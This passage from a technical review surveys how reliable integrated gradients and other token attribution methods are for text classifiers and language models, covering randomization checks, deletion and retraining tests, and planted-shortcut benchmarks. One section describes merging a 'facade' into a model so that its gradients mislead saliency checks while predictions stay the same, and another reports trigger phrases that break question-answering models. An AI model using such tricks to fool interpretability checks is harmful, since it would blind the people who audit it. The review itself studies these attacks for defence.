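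The new path was also less accurate than it should be in theory. The total of the scores typically differed from the change in output by 15% to 31%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 30% to 110% for Discretized IG. Both are far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for IG. With the same number of points, Uniform Discretized IG takes about six times as long as IG.

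### Gradient methods on newer language models

More recent work offers little support for elaborate paths. Aghababaei and colleagues left Discretized IG out of their comparison because it took a lot of computation and hadn't consistently improved on IG for RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues dropped the path altogether. One of their methods, Semantic Scope, is the L2 norm of the gradient of the next word's logit.

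Liu and colleagues also examined the gradients along IG's straight path in LLaMA-3.2, a family of models from Meta. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and belonged almost entirely to the first few tokens. They attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of such models to direct attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. In one example, the plain gradient attributed the prediction of "liberal" mainly to "Columbia", while IG attributed it mainly to the opening words.

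Across six models and two datasets, IG clearly beat gradient times input in only one of 12 comparisons. However, the researchers took the L2 norm of IG's scores, which removes their signs and breaks completeness, so IG might do better with a signed sum. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to decide how to steer a model's answers, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

Models that predict the next word usually have no mask token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding as a missing word. The paper instead uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, and takes the mask as the baseline for IG. Only the two ends of the path from baseline to input are states the model was trained on, though the paper describes the whole path this way.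 In training, a position holds either the mask or a real token, never a mixture of the two.

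## Do text classifiers repeat the image results under randomization?

In image classifiers, IG maps keep the outline of the object after the weights are randomized, mainly because IG multiplies the image into the map. A sentence has no outline to keep, so text could turn out differently. Few researchers have checked, and the two main papers, both from 2021, seem to disagree. In one, IG's token scores changed completely once a classifier's top layer was randomized. In the other, the highest-scored tokens often stayed the same. Much of the disagreement comes from how they turned IG's output into one score per token.

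### The cascade on BERT

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran cascading randomization on Inception, an image classifier, and on BERT, which they had fine-tuned (trained further from its public weights) to label sentences from the SST2 film reviews as positive or negative. They computed IG with and without the input multiplier and ran ten trials per layer, each with new random weights.

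For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared maps by SSIM. From the third randomized layer on, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while the maps with it still showed the picture and had about twice the SSIM. For text, they summed each token's scores over the embedding dimensions and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is about 0 for unrelated scores and −1 if every sign reverses. Once the top layer was randomized, the median similarity was close to zero for both versions of IG and stayed there. They concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization on text than on images.

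They also trained networks on shuffled labels. On MNIST, the multiplier again carried the digit's shape into the map, while the map without it looked random. On text, the highlighted words looked quite different after training on shuffled labels, but the only evidence for this is example sentences.

### Does cancellation explain the difference?

Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons why the multiplier matters less for text. Embeddings have no strong spatial pattern like the one in a photograph, and adding up hundreds of dimensions lets positive and negative terms cancel. A simple model shows what the addition does. If d is the difference between a token's embedding and the baseline, and g is the gradient averaged along IG's path, the two usual token scores are:

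Sum: Σₖ dₖgₖ

L2 norm: √(Σₖ dₖ²gₖ²)

Suppose the values of g in a random network are independent noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The sum is then as likely to be negative as positive, and its standard deviation equals the length of d. With 768 dimensions of similar size, the norm stays within about 3% of the length of d in most random networks. If two tokens have differences of length 1 and 2, their norms will be close to 1 and 2 every time, while their sums will change sign and order from one network to the next.

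So cancellation matters, because without it the multiplier would dominate the scores. But it can't fully explain why text differs from images. The signs in a random image network's IG map are just as unpredictable, so signed similarity should fall to zero for images too.

Text classifiers repeat the image results on Spearman correlation, the one measure Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied to both kinds of input. In an appendix, they report that the correlation for Inception drops to about zero after the first randomization, with or without the multiplier. The median correlation for BERT is also close to zero. The contrast in their conclusion comes from comparing SSIM for images with cosine similarity for text, and SSIM responds to visual structure that a row of token scores doesn't have.

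In practice, a sentence with randomly coloured words is less likely to mislead a reader than an image map that still shows a bird, although a chance highlight on "fantastic" could look convincing.

### How much can a similarity of zero show?

Most of the paper's main results come from single examples, though Kokhlikyan and colleagues then checked these results on sets of ten. Their example sentence for text, "it is such a fantastic movie", has seven tokens, including the opening marker. Two unrelated sets of seven scores have an average cosine similarity of zero, but the standard deviation is about 0.38, so a single comparison could easily give 0.4 or −0.4. A colour image has hundreds of thousands of values, so chance hardly affects the result. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the correlations varied more for text than for images.

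A median near zero can also hide strong resemblances. On a two-class task, a random top layer might preserve the distinction BERT has learned but swap the two labels. If this happened in five of ten trials, the similarities could be close to −1 in those five and close to 1 in the others, giving a median near zero even though the same words mattered in every trial.

They also measured infidelity, the squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. For Inception with the multiplier, the average over ten images rose from 2.8 to over 12 million during the cascade. For BERT, the average over ten sentences stayed below 10⁻¹⁶, which they took as a sign that the explanations were more trustworthy. But infidelity depends on the scale of the output, so a network whose output barely changes can have low infidelity with almost any small attributions.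 The BERT figures are also hard to interpret because the paper reports 0.75 for its example sentence before randomization, about sixteen orders of magnitude above the average.

The larger problem is that noise also has zero similarity with everything, which is why it does so well in the image tests. Comparing two random networks would show how much resemblance comes from the input and architecture alone, and comparing two trained networks would show whether the method gives repeatable scores. If the scores agree between trained networks but not between trained and random ones, they must reflect something the networks learned.

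*GNN-VIEW* (2026) includes the first of these comparisons for a weather-forecasting network. It compares IG maps from the trained network with maps from five randomized copies, the copies' maps with one another, and all the maps with the input. IG and gradient times input both did well, even though the paper shows the randomized copy whose map came closest to the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, recommends random networks as a standard comparison for all interpretability methods. In its text example, which doesn't involve attributions, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a completely random BERT could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A random network used as a baseline therefore evidently still carries some information about the words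 it receives.

### Trained twice, and "untrained"

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared trained networks with each other. They used four pretrained encoders, which turn tokens into context-dependent vectors: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. Three of the four tasks were to classify the sentiment of financial headlines, SST2 sentences and longer IMDB reviews, and the fourth was to identify the profession described in a short biography. For each of the 16 combinations of encoder and task, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the encoder. The two classifiers predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of the test texts. A third, "untrained" model kept the first classifier's encoder but had random weights in the layers above it.

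They measured the overlap between the top quarter of tokens in each pair of models, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. In one example, two models both rated a sentence praising a suspense film as positive. Each model's top set had six tokens, but the sets shared only "at" and "yarn", so the overlap was 2 out of 10, or 20%. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. The averages over all 16 combinations were:

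| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

By this measure, the plain gradient's attributions for a trained model agree as much with those for an "untrained" model as with those for a second trained one. IG distinguishes the two cases slightly better, and only SHAP does so clearly. Zafar and colleagues conclude that both gradient-based and other methods can fail the tests.

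With IG, the two trained models overlapped more than the trained and "untrained" ones in 13 of the 16 combinations, and all three exceptions involved RoBERTa. In one of them, on IMDB, the "untrained" RoBERTa apparently gave the same answer for every review, since removing all the tokens didn't change it. Without that case, the average overlap is 58% for the two trained models and 48% for the trained and "untrained" ones. This is some evidence that IG responds to the top layers, but the effect is modest.

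### How untrained was the untrained model?

The "untrained" models still contained a pretrained encoder, and in some cases its last two layers had also been fine-tuned. On SST2, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy, the four models scored 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%. Swapping the labels of the model that scored 21% would raise its accuracy to 79%. The random layers had therefore preserved much of the distinction between positive and negative reviews, but mostly reversed it in three of the four models.

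Reversing the labels doesn't change which words matter, so a faithful map of magnitudes should stay much the same. The high overlap for the gradient methods is therefore weaker evidence against them. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm for these methods, which drops the signs, while SHAP gives each token one signed score. They compared only texts on which both models gave the same answer. If the random layers had reversed the signs of the words' effects, SHAP's ranking could reverse while the norms stayed the same. That may account for part of SHAP's advantage.

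The choice between norms and signed sums may also explain most of the disagreement between the two papers. For BERT on SST2 with random top layers, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found almost no similarity between signed IG scores, while Zafar and colleagues found a 49% overlap between the tokens with the largest norms, compared with 53% for two trained models. Both results could hold for the same network. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern for IG on images, where the signs changed much sooner than the magnitudes. Neither text paper reports both kinds of score under the same randomization, so this explanation is an inference.

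Zafar and colleagues also removed the highest-scored tokens one by one until the model changed its answer. With the "untrained" BERT on SST2, this took 43% of the tokens with IG scores and 49% with random scores. They count IG's advantage here as another failure, but a method that finds the tokens that influence a network should beat random scores even if the network is untrained. The result does support their advice to run deletion tests on untrained models too, because doing well on the test doesn't prove that the explanation involves anything the model learned.

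A follow-up, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), added up token scores within each sentence and ranked whole sentences. With this change, trained BERT models on IMDB agreed more with each other and less with the "untrained" model. In almost half of the reviews, the top quarter of sentences for the trained and "untrained" models had no overlap. Some of this is due to chance, since two random choices of two sentences from an eight-sentence review share none 54% of the time.

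### Same answers, different words

Low overlap between two trained models' attributions doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed either. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions only when two networks give the same output for every possible input. Two classifiers that choose the same label for 94% of test sentences don't meet that condition. If a review contains two words of praise, one classifier might rely on the first and the other on the second, and accurate attributions would differ. Zafar and colleagues mention such redundancy as a possible cause.

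Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, removed the redundancy by fine-tuning 200 RoBERTa models, each with a different random seed, on ten-word sentences in which only the name "John" or "James" distinguished the classes. They kept 100 models with 100% accuracy, scored the words with a version of LRP for transformers, and correlated each model's scores with the average of the others. The correlations were almost perfect, and only the name scored highly. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, because a missing word can't receive a score and the score has to go elsewhere.

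This is good evidence that LRP scores are repeatable when there is only one word to find, and it suggests that some of the variation on ordinary tasks comes from the models. The evidence doesn't cover IG. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, separating French news reports from opinion pieces. They found that equally accurate models gave noticeably different LRP explanations, and they recommend describing the whole distribution of explanations instead of relying on one model's.

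The results also depend on the attribution method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models whose pretraining had also started from different random weights. Gradient methods agreed less across these models than the paper's own method, ALTI, which tracks how each layer mixes information from different tokens. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the two tests by Zafar and colleagues using attention weights multiplied by their gradients. Attributions from trained models overlapped by 33% to 44% with each other and by 16% to 27% with those from an "untrained" model. The second range is close to the 14% expected by chance, so this method separated trained from "untrained" models better than IG did in the 2021 experiments. However, the overlap between trained models was low.

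### Fully random networks and random labels

Later researchers have mostly varied the seed or the labels, and tests that randomize a text classifier's whole network are rare. One earlier test is in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), which compared five trained and five completely random networks each for BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time. The study didn't test IG.

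Atanasova and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label, with 1 as a perfect score. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient's L2 norm scored 0.615 on trained BERT models and 0.255 on untrained ones, while randomly assigned scores got 0.297. For the LSTM, it scored 0.502 with training and 0.410 without, so even the untrained network's attributions agreed with people much more than chance. On film reviews, the trained LSTM scored barely higher than the untrained one (0.108 against 0.106). Agreement with people measures plausibility, and these results show that a token attribution can be partly plausible because of the architecture or the input alone.

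Their second test is closer to the 2018 question. They checked whether pairs of trained and random networks that differed more in their activations also differed more in their attributions. For gradient times input, the L2 norm gave a higher correlation than the average over dimensions in eight of nine combinations of task and network. For BERT on the sentence-pair task, the average gave a correlation of −0.10 and the norm gave 0.31. Because the average ranks tokens in the same order as the signed sum, this is a reason for caution about the BERT cascade by Kokhlikyan and colleagues. Signed sums may change between networks without following how much the networks differ. But the measure has problems too, since even random scores had a correlation of 0.43 on film reviews with the convolutional network.

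Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT with random labels on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order. They recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest. The classifiers did no better than chance, so no position or token should have stood out. But for ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the first position, while IG's highest scores were spread more evenly over the positions and fell on full stops more often than on commas.

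Kamp and colleagues ruled out sampling noise by comparing models trained with ten different seeds. The distributions of top-scored positions differed more between seeds than they would if every position were equally likely to score highest. This shows that individual models produce uneven attributions, but not that the same positions score highest in every model. The unevenness could also accurately reflect the classifier, because a classifier trained on random labels still computes an output, which may depend more on the first token than on the others. The gradient and IG give different results for the same classifier, which Kamp and colleagues take as evidence that at least some methods add bias. However, the gradient measures sensitivity and IG measures contribution, so their results could differ even if both were accurate.

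## Do token attributions find the words a text classifier uses?

Randomization tests can't show whether the highest scores go to the words a model relies on. Researchers have to change the text and see what the model does to find that out. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) did this with integrated gradients (IG) on three question-answering models in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, and the attributions led them to faults that ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal.

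### Breaking question-answering models

One of the models correctly answered 61.1% of questions about photographs. It correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". But IG gave high scores to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the model still answered "very". Across the dataset, the top scores often went to generic words such as "what" and "there", while nouns often scored close to zero.

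Mudrakarta and colleagues tested both halves of this pattern. They first replaced the subjects of questions with unrelated nouns that consistently got low scores, such as "mornings" or "critter". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had previously got right. They then put empty phrases made of high-scoring words in front of the questions, and compared them with equally empty phrases made of low-scoring words.

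| Phrase before the question | Scores of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

Accuracy falls to 19% when a question counts as wrong if any of the three high-scoring phrases makes the model answer it incorrectly. By the same measure, the three low-scoring phrases reduce accuracy only to 46.9%. Any odd opening might confuse a model, but the attributions predicted which openings would lower accuracy most.

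The second model answered questions about tables by choosing operations such as "take the first row". Four phrases made of trigger words, placed before or after the question, cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. IG also showed that the word "gold" made the model choose the first row for "which nation earned the most gold medals?", which works only if the table lists countries in order of gold medals. On a version of the dataset with altered tables, accuracy fell to 23%.

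The third model answered questions using a passage of text. Other researchers had already attacked such models by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. Among 1,000 of these attacks, those whose added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high IG score from the question failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest.

The photograph model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, because it could guess from the picture. This makes it less striking that the model kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. The paper also doesn't show that IG was the best tool for the job, because the researchers didn't try other attribution methods. Two of them had helped invent IG.

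Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used IG to repair a model. Their classifier looked for toxic comments on Wikipedia. It gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085, and IG attributed most of the first figure to the word "gay". They then trained a classifier with an added penalty on the attributions aᵢ of a list of identity words:

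Loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ aᵢ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144, and overall accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. Pushing IG's scores towards zero brought the two probabilities closer together, which would be unlikely if the scores were unrelated to the classifier's behaviour.

### Deleting the highlighted words

These studies each began with a particular fault. To compare attribution methods more generally, researchers usually delete the highest-scored words and measure how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted class for text x, and r is the set of highlighted words:

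Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good set of words has high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the model's predicted probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only them lowers it very little. Suppose a model gives "a wonderful, moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One method highlights "wonderful" and "moving". Without them the probability is 0.55, and with only them it is 0.93, so comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.02. Another method highlights only "wonderful". Without it the probability is still 0.91, because "moving" remains, and with only "wonderful" it is 0.92. Sufficiency is still good at 0.03, but comprehensiveness is just 0.04.

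DeYoung and colleagues averaged the measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They compared the plain gradient, attention weights and LIME, which hides random sets of words many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The gradient had higher comprehensiveness than random scores on all seven datasets, and LIME had the highest on six. On e-SNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for the gradient and 0.081 for random scores. LIME has an advantage on this test because it computes its scores by hiding words, and the test also removes words.

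Atanasova and colleagues got the opposite order on the same kind of task. They replaced words with a mask token in steps of 10%, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area means performance fell sooner. For BERT on e-SNLI, the area was 38.0 for the L2 norm of the gradient, 48.1 for LIME and 56.1 for random scores. When results were averaged over this test and four others, a gradient method came first or second for every combination of model and dataset. That average covers plausibility as well as faithfulness, and it doesn't include IG.

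On long film reviews, the attribution methods did little better than random scores on the same test. Random scores had an area of 49.3, and the best method for BERT had 49.1, with a standard deviation of about 9 between training runs. A review of several hundred words may contain so much evidence for its label that removing any tenth of the words makes little difference. Zafar and colleagues suggest scoring whole sentences in texts of this kind. In their user study, people labelled texts more accurately with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, and took no longer. This doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the classifier.

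### Nonsense that keeps its label

Deletion tests on text have the same problem as masking pixels in photographs. A classifier learns from whole sentences, so deleting words may lower the predicted probability only because the model handles the remaining fragments poorly.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested models with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient-based importance as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The remaining text was often meaningless to people, although one would expect it to contain the important words. In the paper's best-known example, a model found the answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a passage with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.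 People did much worse with the reduced texts than with the originals.

By the definition above, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than a perfect explanation would get. A good sufficiency score therefore doesn't guarantee that a set of words explains the answer to the full question. DeYoung and colleagues also found negative values, such as −0.079 for LIME on a reading comprehension dataset.

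Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the gradients. Neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and small changes to an input can change how its words rank by gradient. They reduced the problem by training models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The results of Mudrakarta and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their models did ignore much of the question. But input reduction recomputes the gradients after each deletion, so the last few deletions depend on how the model handles fragments of the question. The word left at the end may therefore be weak evidence of how the model processed the original question.

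### Removing words and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar inputs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

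Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

If a method finds the informative pixels, removing the pixels it ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. Accuracy fell less than with random removal for the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation. Two methods that use noisy copies of an image did far better than random, one by averaging the squared attributions across the copies and the other by taking their variance.

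These image results need some caution. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps, and recommends more careful benchmarking as a result. ROAR probably favours them because a new network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but can't guess a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. IG's poor result may therefore partly reflect the shape of its maps.

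Retraining also means testing a different model, which can use evidence that the original ignored. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model relies on "great" and an attribution correctly identifies that word. Once "great" is removed, a new model can learn from "liked" and do just as well, so the correct attribution seems worthless.

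Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, trains a new model, computes new attributions with it, and masks another 10%. "Liked" gets a high score in the second round and is masked too. They summarise each result as the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the method, divided by the largest possible area. A score of 0% means the method does no better than random masking, and 100% means that masking the first 10% of tokens removes all the useful information. They tested an LSTM and RoBERTa on eight datasets. The table shows five: two sets of film reviews, one of sentence pairs, and two of artificial stories with questions (bAbI).

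| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, IG | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, gradient times input | RoBERTa, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| IMDB | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3% | 34.6% | 57.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

IG was the best gradient method for film reviews with both models, but the worst for the artificial stories. On sentence pairs, it was the best for RoBERTa and worse than random for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all text models. They add that IG took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth it.

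Some of the negative scores may come from the test itself. The attributions explain the correct label, so in negative reviews "bad" gets a high score and is removed, while in positive reviews it can stay. A new model can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage. It can make a method look worse than it is, but not better.

In the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's answers, Jain and Wallace (2019) also used gradient scores as a benchmark. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient scores and counted this as evidence against attention as an explanation. Madsen and colleagues object that the gradient scores may themselves be unfaithful to the model, so comparing attention weights with them can't settle whether attention explains the answers.

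Recursive ROAR trains a new model at every step, so it evaluates a method for a type of model and a task, not for the one model a developer wants to understand. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes including masked texts in the original fine-tuning, so that the model learns to handle missing words. The same model can then be used throughout the deletion test, with a separate check at each step for masked texts that differ too much from the training data. This works only for models that have been fine-tuned in this way.

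### Planting the words to find

Bastings and colleagues avoided deletion altogether by deciding in advance which words the model would use. They took three datasets (SST2 and IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and enlarged each by 20% with altered examples. Each altered example was a real text with new tokens inserted, and these tokens alone determined its label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

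- Single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

Sentiment classifiers learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough to convey the sentiment. The two-token shortcuts imitate this pattern.

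Models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with the shortcuts. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is chance. So the planted tokens must have determined the answers, and a good attribution should rank them first. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method puts in the top one or two places. On SST2 it was:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
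|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| IG, unknown or mask token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| IG, padding | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
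| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The norm of the plain gradient identified the shortcut tokens almost perfectly for BERT. Its lowest precision on any dataset was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut on long IMDB reviews. For the LSTM, the gradient norm found the single token but only about half of the two-token shortcuts. On the toxic comments, finding both tokens of the token-in-context shortcut meant going an average of 26 places down the LSTM's ranking, compared with two for BERT.

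Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient instead of its norm reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.41 for the single token. With the mask as the baseline, computing IG from probabilities instead of logits reduced precision from 0.71 to 0.48. Increasing the number of points on IG's path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most cases.

This is the section's most direct evidence about token attributions, but it has limits. All the figures come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and determined the label, while an ordinary word is usually only one of several that indicate it. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently on texts without the shortcut, so a method that finds the planted tokens won't necessarily find the words a model uses in ordinary reviews.

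### Why the rankings disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use the same name for different methods. "Gradient" can mean the gradient's norm or its mean, and LIME's results depend on how many altered texts it uses. For BERT and a single planted token in the toxic comments, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered texts to 1.00 with 3,000. DeYoung and colleagues deleted words while Atanasova and colleagues masked them, which also helps explain why they ranked LIME and the gradient differently on e-SNLI.

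The architecture matters too, and a detail of BERT may explain why gradient times input did so badly. Right after the embeddings, BERT applies layer normalization, which subtracts each vector's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. Doubling a vector's length just before this step therefore has practically no effect on anything that follows. Gradient times input, summed over the dimensions, measures the effect of making the vector longer, so if it is computed before this step, it should be close to zero for every token, however important.

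A simpler function with the same property is f(e₁, e₂) = e₁/√(e₁² + e₂²). At (3, 4), its value is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The products with the input are 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0, while the gradient's norm is 0.16. IG with a zero baseline changes only the lengths of the vectors, so it would rank the tokens as gradient times input does. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, the two methods had identical precision for BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This explanation is still an inference, because Bastings and colleagues suggest only that BERT's skip connections between layers make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's.

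The tests also measure different things. A planted token determines the label, so a method succeeds if it finds the token the model is most sensitive to, whatever the sign of its score. A real film review may mix praise and criticism. In a positive review, a norm can rank "dull" as highly as "wonderful", even though masking "dull" makes the review easier to classify. Signed IG scores can distinguish the two words, which may be why IG did better than the gradient on reviews in Recursive ROAR. However, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that IG gives no general guarantee about the effect of changing a word.

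The one point of agreement is that the norm of the plain gradient did better than signed gradient times input for BERT and RoBERTa in all three studies that allow the comparison. Bastings and colleagues found this for every planted shortcut, and Madsen and colleagues on all eight datasets, though some of those differences were within the margin of error. In the deletion test by Atanasova and colleagues, averaging gradient times input over the dimensions was no better than random scores for BERT on sentence pairs (57.0 against 56.1).

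### Gradients that mislead on purpose

All these comparisons assume that nobody has tampered with the model. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a working text model with a second one, which they called a facade. The facade barely affects the predictions, but its gradients are large enough to dominate those of the original model. The researchers trained facades to direct the gradients to irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of". On sentiment, sentence-pair and question-answering tasks, the merged models misled saliency methods and input reduction, which kept more of the irrelevant words.

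A function can have large gradients and tiny values if it changes direction very quickly. Suppose a model's output is just x₃, and someone adds a facade:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃ + 0.001 × sin(5000(x₁ − x₂))

The added term never changes the output by more than 0.001. But at the input (1, 1, 1) the gradient is (5, −5, 1), so x₁ and x₂ seem five times as important as x₃. IG with a zero baseline gives the same three scores. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because 5 and −5 cancel and the total is still 1.

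Deleting words is a simple defence against misleading attributions. Setting x₁ to 0 in this example changes the output by at most 0.002, while setting x₃ to 0 changes it by 1. Checking the output also shows whether a repair has changed the model's predictions or only its attributions. Liu and Avci trained the attributions of identity words towards zero, which a facade could also do, but they confirmed that the toxicity probabilities had changed as well.

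### Which rankings have lasted?

Results from 2025 and 2026 give stronger support to the finding that the best method depends on the model than to any particular ranking of methods. The advice to use the gradient's norm for BERT may not apply to its successors. Kamp and colleagues (2025) found that ModernBERT's gradients are biased towards the first token, which is a reason to test the gradient's norm again on that model but does not prove that it fails there.

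The evidence on which baseline works best has become less clear. Bastings and colleagues usually got better results for BERT with the mask token as the baseline, as Enguehard did later, but that baseline did worst in tests by Aghababaei and colleagues (2025).

Doubts about whether IG is worth the extra computation have held up better, since IG rarely had a clear advantage over gradient times input in the 2026 comparison by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues. *GrAInS* (2025) favoured IG, but for steering a model's answers rather than finding the words behind a classification.

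A developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut can run the test by Bastings and colleagues on their own type of model. They would plant a similar shortcut in the training data, train a copy of the model, and see which attribution method and settings find it. This takes one extra training run for each kind of shortcut, and it ranks the methods on a model similar to the developer's own instead of on someone else's.

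## How well do these methods work on generative language models?

A sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, while a generative language model chooses each token of its answer from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Users must therefore first decide whether to attribute the logit of one token, the gap between two tokens' logits, or the probability of a whole sentence. A poor choice can produce scores that are accurate but irrelevant to the user's question.

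### Why this word and not that one?

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the top score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

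Their remedy is contrastive attribution. It replaces the logit of the target token, Sₜ, with its lead over the logit of an alternative token, S_f, which they call the foil:

Contrastive gradient times input: Eᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂(Sₜ − S_f)/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the dot means multiplying the matching dimensions and adding up the products. The slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes, so the result is simply the target's score minus the foil's. With invented scores for three of the words:

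| Output | "stop" | "dog" | "from" |
|---|---|---|---|
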